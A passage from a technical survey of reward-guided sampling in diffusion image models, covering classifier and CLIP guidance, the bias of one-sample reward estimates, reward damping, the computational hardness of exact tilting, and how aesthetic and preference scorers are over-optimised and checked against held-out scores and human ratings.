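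In 2021, Katherine Crowson published programs that guided diffusion models with the public version of CLIP, which was trained only on clean images. The programs became popular among people making art with AI. They needed several tricks to produce recognisable pictures, including scoring altered copies of the image, such as random crops, and adding losses to discourage artefacts.

Shen and colleagues later argued that altered copies help because averaging a scorer's gradient over many small changes to the image smooths it, much as averaging over noise does. Adding independent noise to every pixel would take too many copies to be practical, but shifting, resizing, recolouring or masking the image takes only a few. With ten such copies, the gradient pictures from ResNet-50 began to show the birds' colours and shapes. Combined with adaptive step sizes, the method reached a CLIP score of 27.7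 on ImageNet, compared with 25.9 for the best of four earlier training-free methods. The scores came from a larger CLIP model than the one used for guidance.

In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) instead trained CLIP on noised images. They judged the pictures made with this *noised CLIP* to be as good as or better than those from one of Crowson's programs, though their method used no altered copies or extra losses. The two systems used different diffusion models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training CLIP on noised images.

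Their main experiment compared noised CLIP with CFG on a text-to-image model with 3.5 billion parameters. As the guidance became stronger, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than CFG did at the same FID. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the CLIP model used in the evaluation. They therefore asked people to compare pairs of images for photorealism and for how well they matched the caption, with each method set to the guidance strength that people had liked best. The table gives Elo ratings, in which a larger gap means the higher-rated method is more likely to win a comparison.

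| Guidance | Photorealism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| Noised CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| CFG | 82.7 | 110.9 |

These gaps imply that CFG would beat noised CLIP in about 71% of comparisons on photorealism and 62% on matching the caption. People therefore disagreed with the CLIP score, as one would expect from reward hacking. But the gain was partly real, since noised CLIP would beat unguided sampling in about 69% of comparisons on matching the caption, though it hardly improved realism.

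The CLIP model used for evaluation was a different network from the one that guided sampling, but its scores were still inflated. A second CLIP model is therefore a weak check, and the same caution applies to Shen and colleagues' CLIP scores.

### Clean-image classifiers that guide well

Other results suggest that classifiers not trained on noisy images can work well after some adjustment. In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) guided Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional ImageNet model with ordinary ResNet classifiers. They chose their adjustments partly by *calibration*, which measures how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right.

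Each row below changes one part of the method. The rows have different starting points because Ma and colleagues ran them as separate tests.

| Change | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the denoised estimate instead of the noisy image | 8.61 | 7.17 |
| Replacing sharp corners in the network's activation function with smooth curves | 7.17 | 6.61 |
| Weakening the push away from the classifier's current prediction | 6.20 | 5.27 |
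| Adding guidance in the middle of sampling | 5.57 | 5.24 |

The third change deals with gradients that vanish. If f_i is the classifier's logit for class i, the gradient of its log-probability for class c is

∇f_c − Σ_i p_i ∇f_i

Once the classifier is nearly certain of c, p_c is close to 1 and the two terms cancel. The cancellation is correct if the image belongs to the class, but classifiers are often certain too soon. Ma and colleagues roughly halved the second term, so about half of ∇f_c remains when the classifier is certain. The sampler then keeps strengthening the class's features, although it no longer follows the gradient of any label probability.

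Repeating each guidance step, a common technique in training-free methods, improved FID much less. FID was 7.17 with one pass, 7.06 with two and 7.14 with three, while sampling time rose by more than a quarter.

The adjusted ResNet-101 reached an FID of 2.19 on 50,000 images, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier and 2.43 for Ho and Salimans's CFG. A classifier trained on clean images can evidently produce a good FID. However, precision and recall hardly differed between the adjusted ResNets and the noise-aware classifier. The network used to compute FID was also trained on ImageNet, so part of the improvement in FID could come from features that it shares with the ResNets.

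Ma and colleagues also report that the noise-aware classifier was worse calibrated than the ResNet at high noise, and better calibrated only in the last 50 of 250 steps. The comparison favours the ResNet, because the diffusion model was conditioned on the requested class. The denoised estimate given to the ResNet therefore already contained some information about that class, while the noise-aware classifier received only z. Conditioning also makes the task easier than in Shen and colleagues' experiments with unconditional models, because the diffusion model can produce the right class without help from a classifier.

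Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found that for the most confident quarter of their samples, the classifier was almost certain of the class throughout most of sampling. To reduce this premature certainty, they added a penalty that keeps its predictions more spread out across classes. This lowered FID from 2.19 to 2.13 with ResNet-101, so most of the benefit had already come from Ma and colleagues' changes. Fine-tuning the noise-aware classifier for better calibration also lowered its FID, from 6.15 to 5.94 on 10,000 images.

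Vaeth and colleagues tested a harder case, with an unconditional prior that relied on the classifier for the class. They measured how much the classifier's gradient changed between neighbouring noise levels. Scoring the denoised estimate restored most of the lost accuracy, but the gradients still changed more than those of a noise-aware classifier. The remedy was a moving average:

v_new = 0.99 v_old + 0.01 g

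Here g is the current gradient and v is the direction that the sampler follows. Any part of the gradient that stays the same from step to step eventually reaches v at full size, while errors that are independent at each step shrink to about 7% of their original size.

On CelebA, applying the clean classifier directly to noisy images pushed samples so far that sampling could not recover. With the denoised estimate and the moving average, the FID measured against real images of the requested class was 13.9, better than the noise-aware classifier achieved at any guidance strength. The average starts at zero and takes about 69 steps to reach half strength, so it also weakens guidance at high noise. Some of the improvement may come from this delay, which resembles the schedules that guide mainly at middle noise levels.

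The prior can also keep a scorer trained on clean inputs from degrading samples much. *GUIDE* (Cywiński, Deja and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model that had learned only goldfish and tiger sharks. A classifier of all ImageNet classes guided the model towards both one of these fish and something it had never seen. The samples were still fish, but with added features such as the oblong shape of a baguette or a snowy background. At this moderate guidance strength, the sampler raised the classifier's score through changes that were still plausible under the prior.

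### Where noise-aware scorers fail

Training on noisy images teaches a classifier to predict labels, but guidance uses its gradient. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, proved that nearly perfect predictions can come with badly wrong gradients. They multiplied the true label probability by a fine ripple:

1 + δ sin(nx)

The ripple changes the probability by a fraction of at most δ, but it changes the slope of the log-probability by about δn. With δ = 1/n, faster ripples make the predictions more accurate while the gradient error stays the same. In a 50-dimensional test, raising n from 10 to 1,000 reduced the KL divergence between true and predicted labels from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the squared gradient error stayed at 0.34. With larger ripples, δ = 1/√n, the predictions still improved, but the squared gradient error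 rose from about 4 to 300.

Sahu and colleagues also proved that if the classifier is as smooth as the true label probabilities, and its average KL divergence from them is ε², then its squared gradient error is at most of order dε/σ², where d is the number of dimensions. Cutting the KL divergence a hundredfold therefore cuts this bound only tenfold, and they showed that no better dependence on ε is possible. They advise choosing classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy, but acknowledge that typical deep networks may not satisfy all the conditions they assume.

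The guarantee also weakens quickly as guidance gets stronger. It measures the gradient error on noised images of the requested class, which strongly guided samples may no longer resemble. For larger guidance weights γ, the bound on the final sampling error multiplies the squared gradient error by γ² and divides it by the class's frequency raised to the power γ. For one of 1,000 equally common classes, dividing by this term multiplies the error by 1,000 at γ = 1 and by 10¹⁵ at γ = 5. At such weights the theorem gives no useful assurance, even for a smooth and accurate noise-aware classifier, although real samplers may do far better than this worst case.

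## Why estimating the final reward from one sample pushes too hard

Guidance can push too hard even when the scorer is accurate. Dandapanthula and Boffi traced one cause to how samplers estimate the exact guidance term, ∇ log E[exp(λr(x)) | z]. Samplers replace the expectation over all possible clean images with one or a few sampled outcomes. This approximation alone produces reward hacking, even if the data follow a bell curve and the reward is simple and correct.

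### From many outcomes to one

Drawing even one possible outcome used to require a separate sampling run at every step. Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diamond Maps*, and Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, trained networks that draw an outcome in a single step. With k outcomes x₁ to x_k, the sampler follows the gradient of

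log [(exp(λr(x₁)) + … + exp(λr(x_k))) / k]

The estimate is a weighted average of the gradients of λr(x₁) to λr(x_k), with exponentially more weight on outcomes with higher rewards. It approaches the exact term as k grows. However, Potaptchik and colleagues emphasize results with k = 1, which beat a best-of-1,000 baseline on several rewards, but pushing too hard can also raise a reward.

With k = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving λr(x₁). The single outcome has a weight of 1, however good or bad it is. If the reward and the outcomes vary smoothly with z, the average push is the gradient of λ times the average reward. A noise-aware reward model trained with squared error provides the same gradient.

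Dandapanthula and Boffi proved that the randomness of the single draws averages out as the sampling steps get smaller. Smaller steps therefore remove the noise in the estimate but not its bias.

### A case with an exact answer

In the earlier example of a tilt with an exact formula, the data follow N(0, 1) and the reward is −(x − a)². At noise level σ, the possible clean values behind z follow a bell curve with mean m = z/(1 + σ²) and variance v = σ²/(1 + σ²). Up to a constant, the two methods follow the gradients of

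exact: −λ(m − a)²/(1 + 2λv)

one sample, on average: −λ(m − a)²

The push from a one-sample estimate is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λv. At λ = 1, this factor is 3 at the highest noise levels, 2 at σ = 1 and close to 1 at the end of sampling. At λ = 10, it starts at 21. Exact guidance can be gentler early on because many outcomes are still possible, including some near a.

The values below come from formulas that Dandapanthula and Boffi derived for the finished samples. The mean is given as a fraction of the distance from the data's centre to *a*.

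| λ | Mean, exact | Mean, one sample | Variance, exact | Variance, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 0.000000002 |

At λ = 1, the one-sample estimate moves the mean past a, the point with the highest reward, and leaves less than half the correct variance. At λ = 10, almost no variety remains.

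One-sample guidance still overshoots the average reward of exact tilting. With a = 3 and λ = 1, it raises the average reward by 1.1 but adds 3.6 nats of KL divergence from the prior. At this reward scale, 3.6 extra nats should raise the average reward by at least 3.6.

The mean can pass a because the denoised estimate m is closer to the data's centre than z/√(1 + σ²), the point where a deterministic sampler would end up without further guidance. If m has just reached a at σ = 1, that endpoint is already 1.41a, and later guidance only partly corrects this. Dandapanthula and Boffi also analysed a method that evaluates the reward at the deterministic endpoint instead of at a random outcome. That method never overshoots, but at λ = 1 it leaves a variance of only 0.002.

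The bias depends on the shape of the reward. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) traces the bias to taking the logarithm of an estimated average. In the paper's example of Gaussian data with the reward r(x) = x, the bias disappears because every outcome gives the same gradient, so the sampler's weighting has no effect.

Takakura and colleagues propose replacing the exact guidance term with λ times the gradient of the average reward, which points in the direction that improves the reward most at each moment. A sampler can estimate this term without bias. In the example with reward −(x − a)², however, the term equals the average one-sample push, so an unbiased estimate of it is still stronger than exact guidance.

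### How little extra samples help

In the Gaussian case, Dandapanthula and Boffi proved that, for a given starting noise, using k outcomes instead of one moves the finished sample by at most a constant times √(ln k). The constant depends on λ and the spread of the data, but not on the number of dimensions. Doubling the limit from its value at k = 8 requires 8⁴ = 4,096 outcomes.

The limit grows slowly because extra outcomes help mainly through the few that land unusually close to a. The largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution averages at most √(2 ln k), which is 2.0 for eight draws and 3.7 for a thousand.

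The one-sample error, by contrast, grows in proportion to the distance to a. At λ = 1, the mean is off by 0.41 times that distance. When a is distant, correcting the error therefore takes a number of outcomes that grows exponentially with the squared distance. When a is close to the data, a few extra outcomes may still help noticeably.

### Distant modes

A second failure occurs when the data form separate clusters, or *modes*, and one has a much higher reward. Exact guidance can steer towards a distant mode because the exponential gives an unlikely outcome a large influence if its reward is high enough.

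For example, suppose a distant mode has probability 0.001 given z, and its reward is 10/λ higher than the nearby mode's. A small change in z that makes the distant mode slightly more likely raises the exact objective about 96 times as much as it raises λ times the average reward. A single sample will also usually come from the nearby mode, and its gradient then contains almost no information about the distant one.

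Dandapanthula and Boffi proved an extreme version of this. Half the data lie in a cluster to the right of zero and half in a cluster to the left, where the reward is lower by R. With λR = 5, the tilted distribution puts 99.3% of samples on the right. Guidance with any finite number of sampled outcomes puts only 50% there, because the reward is flat on both sides and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Running the sampler n times and keeping the result with the highest reward compensates, because it fails only if all n runs end on the left, which has probability 1/2ⁿ.

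One-sample guidance fails less completely if the reward has a slope. In a simulation with a smooth reward peaking near the right-hand cluster, it did shift samples to the right.

### Damping the reward scale

Since the excess push in the Gaussian case is a known factor, one can divide it out. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this *reward damping*. If the data have standard deviation s in every direction, the damped reward scale at noise level σ is

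λ(σ) = λ/(1 + 2λv), where v = s²σ²/(s² + σ²)

For s = 1 and λ = 10, the scale starts at about 0.48 and rises to 10 as the noise disappears. Like the rising CFG schedules, damping weakens guidance at high noise. It requires no extra outcomes. It recovers the tilted distribution exactly when the data are Gaussian with equal width in all directions.

A smaller constant scale can bring the samples close to the target distribution when λ is small. For a target with λ = 1 and s = 1, one-sample guidance at a constant scale of 0.55 gives the correct variance and moves the mean 0.77 of the way to a, instead of the correct 0.67. For λ = 10, a constant scale of 1.52 gives the correct variance but moves the mean past a, to 1.23 of the distance instead of the correct 0.95.

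For real images, users have to tune s. In simulations with two Gaussian clusters, damping restored the lost variance better than using eight outcomes did, with an eighth of the computation. When the reward had two peaks, damping only partly corrected the problem.

### Tests on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi then guided FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, using Diamond Maps to draw the outcomes. They tested three rewards. The first, *blueness*, is the average blue value minus the average red and green values. The second compares the brightness of a circle in the top right of the picture with that of the rest. The third is ImageReward, whose own errors may also affect the results.

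| Reward | Requested scene | One sample, constant scale | One sample, damped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueness | An artist by candlelight | Flat blue, with the artist or candles missing | Very blue, with the artist and warm candlelight |
| Blueness | A fox in a sweater | The fur loses its orange | Orange fur, blue sweater and background |
| Brightness | A welder | The welder disappears | The welder remains |
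| ImageReward | An archaeologist brushing talismans | Unnatural, with no brush | More natural, with a visible brush |
| ImageReward | A miner in a split scene, above and below ground | A single scene | The split remains |

The results for the artist and the welder show that reward hacking can occur without a learned scorer. Both rewards measure exactly what they are meant to measure, and the sampler increases them by removing the subject of the picture.

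The evidence from these five tests is much weaker than that for the Gaussian results, which are proved formulas. It consists of selected images, four per setting, with reward scales chosen separately for each prompt. It includes no averages or held-out scores.

They also do not isolate the one-sample bias. The blueness and brightness rewards only add and subtract pixel values, and such rewards produce no bias when the data is Gaussian. FLUX.1's images are not Gaussian, and it generates compressed latents instead of pixels. Some bias is therefore possible, but the formula does not predict how much.

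The sampler also rescaled every gradient to length 1 for numerical stability. In the Gaussian case with equal width in all directions, the average one-sample gradient differs from the exact gradient only in length, so this rescaling would remove the bias.

Damping may have helped mostly by weakening guidance overall. Most of the damped runs used λ = 100 and s = 0.1, which give a scale of about 33 at high noise and only 36 at σ = 0.3. The tests also included constant scales below 100, but these were usually 50. Only the artist test included one close to the damped value, at 30.

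A further test on FLUX.1 does report averages, over 20 images per method. The prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign, and the reward came from a vision-language model that judged whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table gives the average probability of "yes".

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| One sample | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
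| Eight samples | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| One sample, damped | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

One-sample guidance lowered the probability it was meant to raise. With damping, guidance raised the probability, but the gain over no guidance is within the margin of error. Choosing the best of 16 unguided images worked about as well as any combination with guidance. The same vision-language model supplied the reward, selected the best image and scored the result, so the test does not show whether people would find the sign more readable.

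### When exact tilting is computationally hard

Better estimates cannot solve the problem for every prior and reward. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies how much computation tilting requires when the prior's scores are exact.

Linear rewards are easy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with a list of weights b, the score of the noised tilted distribution is

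b + score(z + σ²b)

The sampler evaluates the prior's score at a shifted point and adds b, so it doesn't need to draw outcomes. The blueness reward is of this kind for a model that works directly on pixels. With a trained network, though, the shifted point may be unlike the points the network was trained on. Moitra and colleagues leave open the effect of score errors.

Exact tilting can become intractable with a reward of −c(w·x)², which favours images whose weighted sum w·x is close to zero. The proof uses whole-number weights w and a prior in which each pixel is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The reward is highest when the weighted sum is zero, which happens when the signs divide the weights into two groups with equal totals. For example, the weights 3, 1, 2 and 2 can be divided so that 3 + 1 = 2 + 2.

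Deciding whether such a division exists is the *partition problem*, which is NP-hard. If solutions exist and c is large enough, the tilted distribution puts more than 99% of its probability on them. A fast and sufficiently accurate sampler would therefore find one with probability above 90%. Every problem whose solutions are quick to check would then have a fast randomized algorithm, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

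This is a worst-case result. The reward in the earlier Gaussian example has the same quadratic form, and tilting a Gaussian by it is easy. The proof also allows the weights to be exponentially large, and it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in their size. Moitra and colleagues suspect that no such algorithm exists.

An efficient algorithm does exist if the sign is reversed, so that the reward grows with the square of the weighted sum. It also works for a reward made from a few such squares, but not from an unlimited number. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends this result to convex rewards (those that curve upwards) that depend on only a few weighted sums of the pixels. The running time grows exponentially with the number of sums but only moderately with the number of pixels.

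Another way to stay close to the prior is to penalize how far each sample moves, measured by Wasserstein distance, instead of penalizing KL divergence. Sampling then becomes tractable for rewards that curve downwards, including the one in the hardness proof, because the sampler can take an ordinary sample and find the nearby point that best balances reward and distance.

This changes the result as well as the computation. In their example, the data form two equal clusters around −2 and 2, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². Tilting keeps both clusters but reduces the left one's share from 50% to about 11%. The alternative moves each sample halfway towards 2, so the left cluster ends up around 0, where the prior's density is about 3% of its peak.

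## Aesthetic and human-preference scorers as guides

Visual appeal and fit to the prompt are harder to define than blueness, but users want them more often. Scorers for these qualities are usually networks trained on human judgements, and strong guidance can exploit the networks' errors.

### How the scorers are built

Four scorers appear in much of this research.

| Scorer | Built on | Human judgements | Uses the prompt |
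|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | 176,000 ratings of single images, from 1 to 10 | No |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-and-text network | About 137,000 expert comparisons | Yes |
| PickScore | CLIP | About 500,000 choices between two images by users of a public website | Yes |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 choices covering 433,760 pairs of images | Yes |

Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) explain in *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* that the aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's encoding of an image as input. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes the data behind ImageReward and PickScore, and *NoiseAR* (2025) gives the figures for HPSv2.

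ImageReward and PickScore learn from comparisons through the *Bradley–Terry model*. If images A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

An image that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scorer to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. It therefore fits the differences between images that people compared, but does little to constrain the scores of images unlike them.

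The scorers also pick up biases from their training data. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed areas. They also cite earlier findings that such scorers favour smooth images with little detail. They attribute these biases to coarse rating criteria, training images from outdated generators and the subjectivity of taste. Annotators agreed on only 65.7% of ImageReward's test comparisons.

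Style can also outweigh the prompt in these scores. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, picked the preferred image 76.8% of the time on HPSv2's test set, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward, which does. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that a generator can raise such scores through brightness, contrast, saturation or style while ignoring the prompt. The archaeologist image in which the brush disappeared under ImageReward guidance may be an example.

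A scorer's bias that barely affects the ranking of ordinary images can have a large effect when a sampler optimizes the score. Suppose each extra unit of red adds 0.2 to the score, and the images that people compared differ by at most two units of red. Among those images, redness raises the predicted preference from 50% to at most 60%. A sampler that adds 15 units raises the score by 3 points, which corresponds to a predicted 95% chance of being preferred.

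One remedy is to make such features less informative during training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) randomly changes each image's brightness, contrast and saturation while training a scorer on about 5 million votes. The paper still adds a separate penalty for reward hacking.

### Gradients at each step

The most direct way to optimize for a scorer's output is to add the scorer's gradient, usually computed from the denoised estimate, at each sampling step. The prior's score still pulls the sample towards the data, but a larger reward scale λ makes this pull relatively weaker.

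Gradient guidance can also fail to raise the reward. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested a method that estimates the gradient from many sampled outcomes. With 100 outcomes per estimate, the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 5.22, lower than the 5.37 without guidance. They argue that the gradient of a complex reward is impossible to estimate without a complete generation.

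### Optimizing the noise

Their alternative, *Direct Noise Optimization* (DNO), repeatedly runs the whole sampler to turn noise z into a finished image M(z), scores the image and adjusts z to raise the reward r(M(z)). Tang and colleagues optimize both the starting noise and the fresh noise added at each of 50 steps, because adjusting both raises the reward faster.

The generator does not change, so every result is still one of its outputs. But it is reliable only for noise like the noise used in training. In high dimensions, such noise has a very predictable length. FLUX.1-schnell, a fast text-to-image model, takes a vector of 65,536 random values, whose length is almost always within 3 units of 256. All-zero noise has the highest density but practically never occurs.

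Optimization can move the noise away from this typical range. In a simple test, Tang and colleagues trained a model on points in a ring between 0.8 and 1.2 units from the centre, then optimized for a reward that peaked at about 2 units. After 1,000 steps, every sample had left the ring. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 steps of optimizing for brightness turned a "black duck" white.

To prevent this, DNO can penalize unusual noise. It splits the noise into m short pieces of k values and measures the distance of the average piece from zero. For ordinary noise, the probability that this distance exceeds M is less than

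2 exp(−mM²/(2k))

With 16,384 values split into pairs, the distance is typically about 0.014. If optimization raises it to 0.1, the bound falls to about 3 in a billion. A second test checks the covariance of the pieces. The penalty uses the logarithms of both bounds, averaged over random reorderings of the values.

When averaged over all possible orderings, the penalty depends on which values the noise contains but not on where they are. Noise with a visible pattern can therefore receive a low penalty, as long as its values have the right overall distribution.

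*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) targets such patterns directly. The method uses a Fourier transform to split the noise into frequencies, because a pattern concentrates its strength in a few of them. It then divides the frequencies into blocks of 16 and sets the sum of the magnitudes and the sum of their squares in each block to the values expected for random noise. This projection is applied to every gradient and to the noise after every update, so no single frequency can dominate.

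### Weighted populations

A third approach, *sequential Monte Carlo*, generates several images in parallel. At each step it copies the promising candidates and drops others. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, use this approach in a method called DAS. DAS uses reward guidance to propose candidates for the next step, estimates their rewards from their denoised estimates, and calculates how likely the unguided prior was to produce them. In the standard form of the method, a candidate's weight is

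(probability of the step under the prior / its probability under guidance) × exp(change in λr)

The ratio in this formula keeps the samples close to the prior. If guidance made a step 20 times more likely than under the prior, the ratio divides the candidate's weight by 20. To offset this, λr must rise by log 20, or about 3. DAS also uses *tempering*, which introduces the reward gradually because early estimates are unreliable.

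*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) notes that the method samples the tilted distribution exactly only with infinitely many candidates and exact estimates of the future reward. With a small population, the method can only reweight the candidates it has, so if guidance has pushed all of them off-distribution, it keeps the least bad ones. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that most partly generated samples carry little information about their final reward.

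Sampling without gradients is slow because the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the divergence between the prior and the target. Goyal and colleagues therefore combine gradients with selection in UniCoDe. It runs four candidates, adds the scorer's gradient to each at regular intervals, and selects among them every five steps. Unlike DAS, it selects by estimated reward alone, without correcting for how unlikely the guided step was under the prior.

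### Results on held-out scorers

Tang and colleagues optimized one of three scorers at a time (the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 or PickScore) and used the other two as checks. With the noise penalty, DNO raised the aesthetic score from 5.37 to 7.20 in three minutes per image. Generating images for ten minutes and keeping the best one reached only 6.53. Without the penalty, optimizing the aesthetic score lowered HPSv2 and PickScore. The penalty prevented this without noticeably slowing the optimization.

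Hwang and Sung compared several methods on FLUX.1-schnell, using 200 optimization steps for each. Only the aesthetic predictor guided the optimization. PickScore and HPSv2 scores are multiplied by 100 in this table and below.

| Method | Aesthetic | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.993 | 21.9 | 29.6 | 0.83 |
| No constraint on the noise | 7.007 | 21.3 | 26.8 | 0.41 |
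| Tang and colleagues' penalty | 7.024 | 21.8 | 28.6 | 0.70 |
| Earlier frequency penalty | 7.133 | 22.0 | 29.2 | 0.75 |
| Hwang and Sung's projection | 8.908 | 22.0 | 29.9 | 0.85 |

The projection reached 8.908, while the other methods reached at most 7.133. None of the projection's held-out scores fell. Tuning the penalty strength raised the best competitor's score only to 7.23. Constraining the noise cannot raise the highest reachable score, so the projection's lead over unconstrained optimization must come from a more efficient search. The projection reached 7.12 after 60 steps.

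When Hwang and Sung loosened the constraint by using a single block for all the frequencies, the aesthetic score still rose to 7.88, but PickScore fell to 21.1 and HPSv2 to 26.2, both below their values without optimization.

The projection did not noticeably reduce diversity across 1,125 images, as measured by the Inception Score and the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains. But the FID between optimized and unoptimized images was 26.8, compared with 14.5 between two unoptimized sets made from different noise. Hwang and Sung call this shift a genuine improvement, although this comparison shows only that the images changed.

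DAS also did well in a comparison that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran to test their own method in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*. They optimized the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and kept ImageReward as a check. They measured diversity as the average perceptual difference between images.

| Method | Aesthetic | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
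| Original model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning with the scorer's gradient | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

DAS and fine-tuning reached the same aesthetic score, but only fine-tuning reduced diversity and held-out reward. A high score alone therefore does not show that a method has over-optimized, because over-optimization also depends on how the method reached that score.

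The results for UniCoDe are harder to interpret. Goyal and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic predictor on 51 animal prompts. All values below are relative to the unguided model. Like FID, CMMD measures the distance between sets of images, but it uses CLIP features instead of Inception features.

| Method | Aesthetic | FID | CMMD | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
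| Selection among 40 candidates | 1.19 | 1.04 | 1.92 | 1.003 |
| Universal guidance (gradients only) | 1.26 | 1.74 | 3.67 | 0.968 |
| UniCoDe | 1.61 | 1.03 | 3.12 | 1.003 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that UniCoDe avoids reward hacking, based on its steady CLIP score and example images. But CMMD tripled while FID barely moved, so the images changed mainly in ways that affect CLIP features but not Inception features. Either a new artistic style or changes that exploit errors in CLIP could cause this. The CLIP score can't be used to tell which happened, because the aesthetic predictor is itself built on CLIP.

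### When scorers share their errors

A held-out scorer can miss reward hacking if it shares the optimized scorer's errors, because its score may rise as those errors grow. Shared errors are likely among these scorers. The aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 all use CLIP, according to *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026). If CLIP encodes an artefact in the same way as an attractive feature, all three can reward the artefact. ImageReward uses BLIP, so it is a somewhat better check. But people's taste for vivid colours can bias every scorer trained on their choices, whatever network it uses.

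A steady held-out score is even weaker evidence that people would like the images better. In Hwang and Sung's test, the aesthetic score rose by almost 3 points on a scale that ends at 10, while PickScore rose by about 0.1. PickScore had plenty of room to rise, since it went from 22.7 to 26.6 when they optimized it directly on 1,000 prompts. If the images had become much more appealing, the score from a good model of human preference should have risen more. The result is still good evidence that the images did not collapse.

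Scorers that share CLIP can still disagree. In the test on 1,000 prompts, HPSv2 rose from 28.6 to 31.5 and PickScore also rose, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.71 to 5.62. This disagreement is informative because the shared network makes the scorers more likely to agree.

### What people think of over-optimized images

Shen, Li and colleagues compared scorers directly with human ratings. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev to raise its HPSv2 (version 2.1) score, generated images for 500 prompts, and had five trained annotators rate the results for each prompt. Fine-tuning changes the generator instead of steering it, but it exploits the same scorers. The last column gives the share of images rated excellent overall.

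| Method | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.87 | 22.7 | 1.12 | 28.9 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 5.90 | 23.0 | 1.20 | 29.8 | 3.1% |
| DanceGRPO | 6.02 | 22.8 | 1.22 | 29.7 | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 6.03 | 23.0 | 1.22 | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 6.19 | 23.0 | 1.12 | 28.9 | 29.4% |

ReFL, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align raised all four scores, but annotators rated fewer of their images excellent. Three of the scorers were not used in training, and ImageReward does not use CLIP, so even agreement between different networks did not reveal the problem. DanceGRPO's images often had a glossy finish and bright outlines around objects.

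The scorers failed in the opposite way on SRPO, the researchers' own method. The share of excellent images rose more than fivefold, but HPSv2 and ImageReward hardly changed, and PickScore was almost identical for SRPO and Direct-Align. SRPO scores each image twice, once with words such as "realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted style, and optimizes the difference. Subtracting the scores removes much of the bias that does not depend on the prompt, such as a general preference for red.

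The table gives no margins of error, and the declines are only one or two percentage points. The share rated excellent also does not reflect changes among the lower ratings. Even so, all three methods showed declines, and the gain from SRPO is far too large to be a rounding effect.

In a further test, people judged many more images to be too saturated, too smooth or short of detail when fine-tuning with PickScore covered only the last quarter of the noise levels than when it covered only the first. This suggests that guidance with a preference scorer may also be riskiest near the end of sampling, when texture and colour are still changing but the layout is fixed.

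### Preference models that read noisy images

The four scorers in the first table are noise-unaware, so a sampler has to give them denoised estimates or finished images. Zhang and colleagues built a noise-aware preference model, DRM, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They removed the last three layers of its main network and added a small network that outputs a score. They trained it on 1.4 million human comparisons, adding noise at a random level to both images in each pair and applying the Bradley–Terry loss.

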